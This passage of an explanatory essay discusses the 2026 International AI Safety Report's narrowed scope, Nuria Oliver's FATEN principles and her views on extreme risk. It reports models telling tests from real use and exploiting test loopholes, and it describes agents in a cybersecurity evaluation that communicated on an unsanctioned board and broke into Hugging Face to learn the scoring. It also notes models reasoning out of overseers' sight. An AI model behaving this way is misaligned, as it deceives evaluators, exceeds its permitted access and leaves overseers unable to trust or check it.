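- unreliable systems
- loss of control
- effects on the labour market
- risks to human autonomy

Bengio writes in his foreword that he narrowed the scope "following extensive consultation", without saying whom he consulted. He and the writers give two main reasons. The evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest, so a careful survey is most useful there. A narrower report would also complement other work, especially by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which could consider the broader effects on rights, fairness and privacy.

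The first reason does not fully explain the selection. The second edition kept fake content, although the 2026 report says there is now robust evidence of its harm, and dropped bias and privacy, although the 2025 chapters had found large gaps in the evidence on both. The division of labour with the UN explains more, but for a time it left nobody clearly in charge of the dropped subjects. The UN General Assembly approved its panel's members only in February 2026, the month the report came out, according to the Spanish Government's *The Spaniard Román Orús, appointed by the United Nations as a member* (2026). Orús, the panel's Spanish member, is a physicist who co-founded Multiverse Computing.

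Some of the material on inequality remains in the chapter on capabilities. In one study cited there, AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the US but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. An evaluation across 83 languages found much weaker performance in languages with few digital resources or a non-Latin script. Models may also overlook poorer areas when asked to recommend places such as restaurants. Bengio and colleagues present these as limits on what AI can do, whereas a chapter on bias would have covered who suffers from them and what developers can do about it.

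### Two findings and where they stand now

AI agents had learned to complete longer tasks. Researchers measure this by timing human professionals on software tasks, giving agents the same tasks, and finding the task length at which the agents succeed at a chosen rate. In late 2025 the best agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. At a 50% success rate, they could handle tasks of just over two hours. The task length for 80% success had been doubling about every seven months. If that continued, it would reach several hours in 2027 and several days by 2030.

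Bengio and colleagues cautioned that these results might not carry over to ordinary work, because the test tasks are well specified, while real projects often involve incomplete information and other people. An 80% success rate is too low for many jobs, and even a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent. In one study, AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although they believed it was making them faster.

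If the trend had continued, by December 2026 the 80% figure would be a little over an hour and a half, and the 50% figure about seven hours. The strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has at least kept pace.

Other limits on AI described in the report are out of date. According to the report, most experts agreed that AI could not complete multi-day projects on its own or solve mathematical problems that need novel insight. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Credit for the solution is disputed, and SMC España's *Inteligencia artificial, sus ‘superpoderes’ y el relato apocalíptico* (2026) mentions accusations of plagiarism from mathematicians.

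Testing models before release had become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguished tests from real use and more often exploited loopholes in the tests. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, so developers could release it without discovering a dangerous capability.

This problem has become more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that models increasingly solve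 hard problems without visible reasoning, which gives overseers less to check.

Like the interim report, the 2026 Report concluded that current systems were not capable enough to pose a risk of loss of control. The break-in makes reassuring test results harder to trust, but it does not show that people have permanently lost control.

### What Oliver asks of an AI system

Oliver summarises her own priorities in the acronym FATEN. She went through it letter by letter in the February 2024 interview that the Ajuntament de Barcelona republished, and said that people should demand these things of "any AI system". FATEN therefore applies to a narrow program that screens job applicants as much as to a chatbot. Most letters stand for more than one idea:

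- F is for fairness. Algorithms can discriminate because their training data are biased, because of the choice of algorithm, or because someone uses a model in the wrong context. Oliver wants guarantees of non-discrimination.
- A is for autonomy, meaning people's capacity to decide their own thoughts and actions. Oliver says that she has herself built computational models of people's desires, personality and behaviour, and that such models can influence decisions subliminally. A is also for accountability, or clarity about who is responsible for an algorithm's decisions, and for augmentation, using AI to complement human intelligence instead of replacing it.
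- T is for trust and for transparency. People should be able to understand why a system reached a decision, what data it collects about them and why, and whether they are dealing with a machine or a person.
- E is for education, from compulsory schooling to the training of politicians. Oliver also places beneficence here, by which she means maximising the good that AI does, with sustainability, diversity and truthfulness.
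- N is for non-maleficence, or minimising harm. It includes prudence, security, reliability, reproducibility and privacy.

These are requirements for how people should build and use AI, while the International AI Safety Report only surveys evidence. The table compares the two by subject, showing which of her concerns have a section in each full edition.

| Oliver's concern | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
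|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Section on bias | Outside the scope, apart from uneven performance across languages and places |
| Autonomy | Section on manipulation of public opinion | Sections on manipulation and on risks to human autonomy |
| Education | No section | No section |
| Sustainability | Section on the environment | Outside the scope |
| Security and reliability | Sections on cyberattacks and unreliable systems | Sections on both |
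| Privacy | Section on privacy | Outside the scope |

The 2026 edition dropped fairness and privacy and added a section on autonomy. Comparing these changes with Oliver's priorities is an outside interpretation, not her own, and it is not evidence that she influenced either edition. Many people worry about autonomy, and the writers had their own reasons to include it.

The match on autonomy is also only partial. The new section is mostly about the habits people develop with AI. According to the executive summary, early evidence suggests that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage "automation bias", the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. Tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and a small share of them show signs of greater loneliness and less social contact. These findings relate more to Oliver's idea of augmentation than to her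 worry about subliminal influence, which fits better with the section on manipulation. In that section, Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, but that its use for manipulation in the real world is not yet widespread.

The table omits transparency because both editions discuss it throughout rather than in a separate section. Oliver would probably share the 2026 Report's complaint that outsiders know little about how companies develop, test and use their most advanced models, especially those they keep in-house.

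### Her views on extreme risks

Nine months before she joined the panel, Oliver set out her views on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. In *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay first published in El País, Oliver (2023) criticised an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. The letter called for a pause of at least six months in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio was among its prominent supporters.

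She agreed with the letter that AI needed governance, but had several objections to its proposal. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 could do, so "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to apply. Six months was far too short, since the EU had already spent more than two years on its AI Act.

Her main objection was that the letter drew attention away from harms AI was already causing and towards a "hypothetical superhuman and uncontrolled AI". She blamed the influence of longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-term future should be a leading moral priority. She argued that longtermists could justify ignoring poverty and inequality as long as these did not threaten humanity's existence.

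Oliver was arguing mainly about priorities and did not try to estimate how likely a catastrophe was. The part about longtermism is weaker than the rest, because someone who expects a dangerous system within a few years can worry about it for the sake of people alive today, without any view on the distant future. Her point about attention does not depend on longtermism, and it applies fairly well to the 2026 Report. The harms that she said "should be our priority" included the four subjects that the report dropped, which were bias, privacy violations, the use of creators' work without consent and the carbon footprint of large models. Others on her list, such as manipulation and false output, stayed in.

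She returned to the subject in September 2026, at a press briefing organised by SMC España, the Spanish branch of a network that connects journalists with scientists. A former Anthropic employee had just warned that AI could cause human extinction before the end of the decade, and several chief executives had called for a slowdown. The other two speakers dismissed the extinction warnings. Ramón López de Mántaras, founder of a Spanish AI research institute, saw them as marketing, a distraction and an attempt to avoid responsibility. Senén Barro, who directs a research centre in Santiago de Compostela, said there was no basis for claiming that an existential risk was imminent, but he worried about cybersecurity and the lack of controls.

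Oliver explained why the tools are already dangerous, even leaving aside their deliberate use in cyberattacks. SMC España puts her remarks under a heading about unpredictable behaviour. Agencia SINC's *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades*, apparently about the same briefing, attributes to three Spanish experts as a group the stronger position that talk of extinction is a smokescreen for immediate problems and that developers should be directly liable for "cybercrimes" committed by their models. That fits Oliver's 2023 essay, but a summary of three people's views is weak evidence of what she said.

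The charge that AI warnings are marketing may well be true of some companies, but it cannot explain every warning. Bengio works at a university and a non-profit and has no chatbot to sell. A company's motives are also weak evidence of whether its warning is correct.

Present harms and extreme risks are also harder to separate than they were in 2023. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did immediate damage for which someone should arguably be liable, as the Spanish experts wanted. They also pursued a goal nobody had given them, the kind of behaviour that worries researchers who study loss of control. Oliver's concern with unpredictable systems may therefore overlap with theirs, even if she rejects the language of extinction. She is not known to have commented on the 2026 Report itself.
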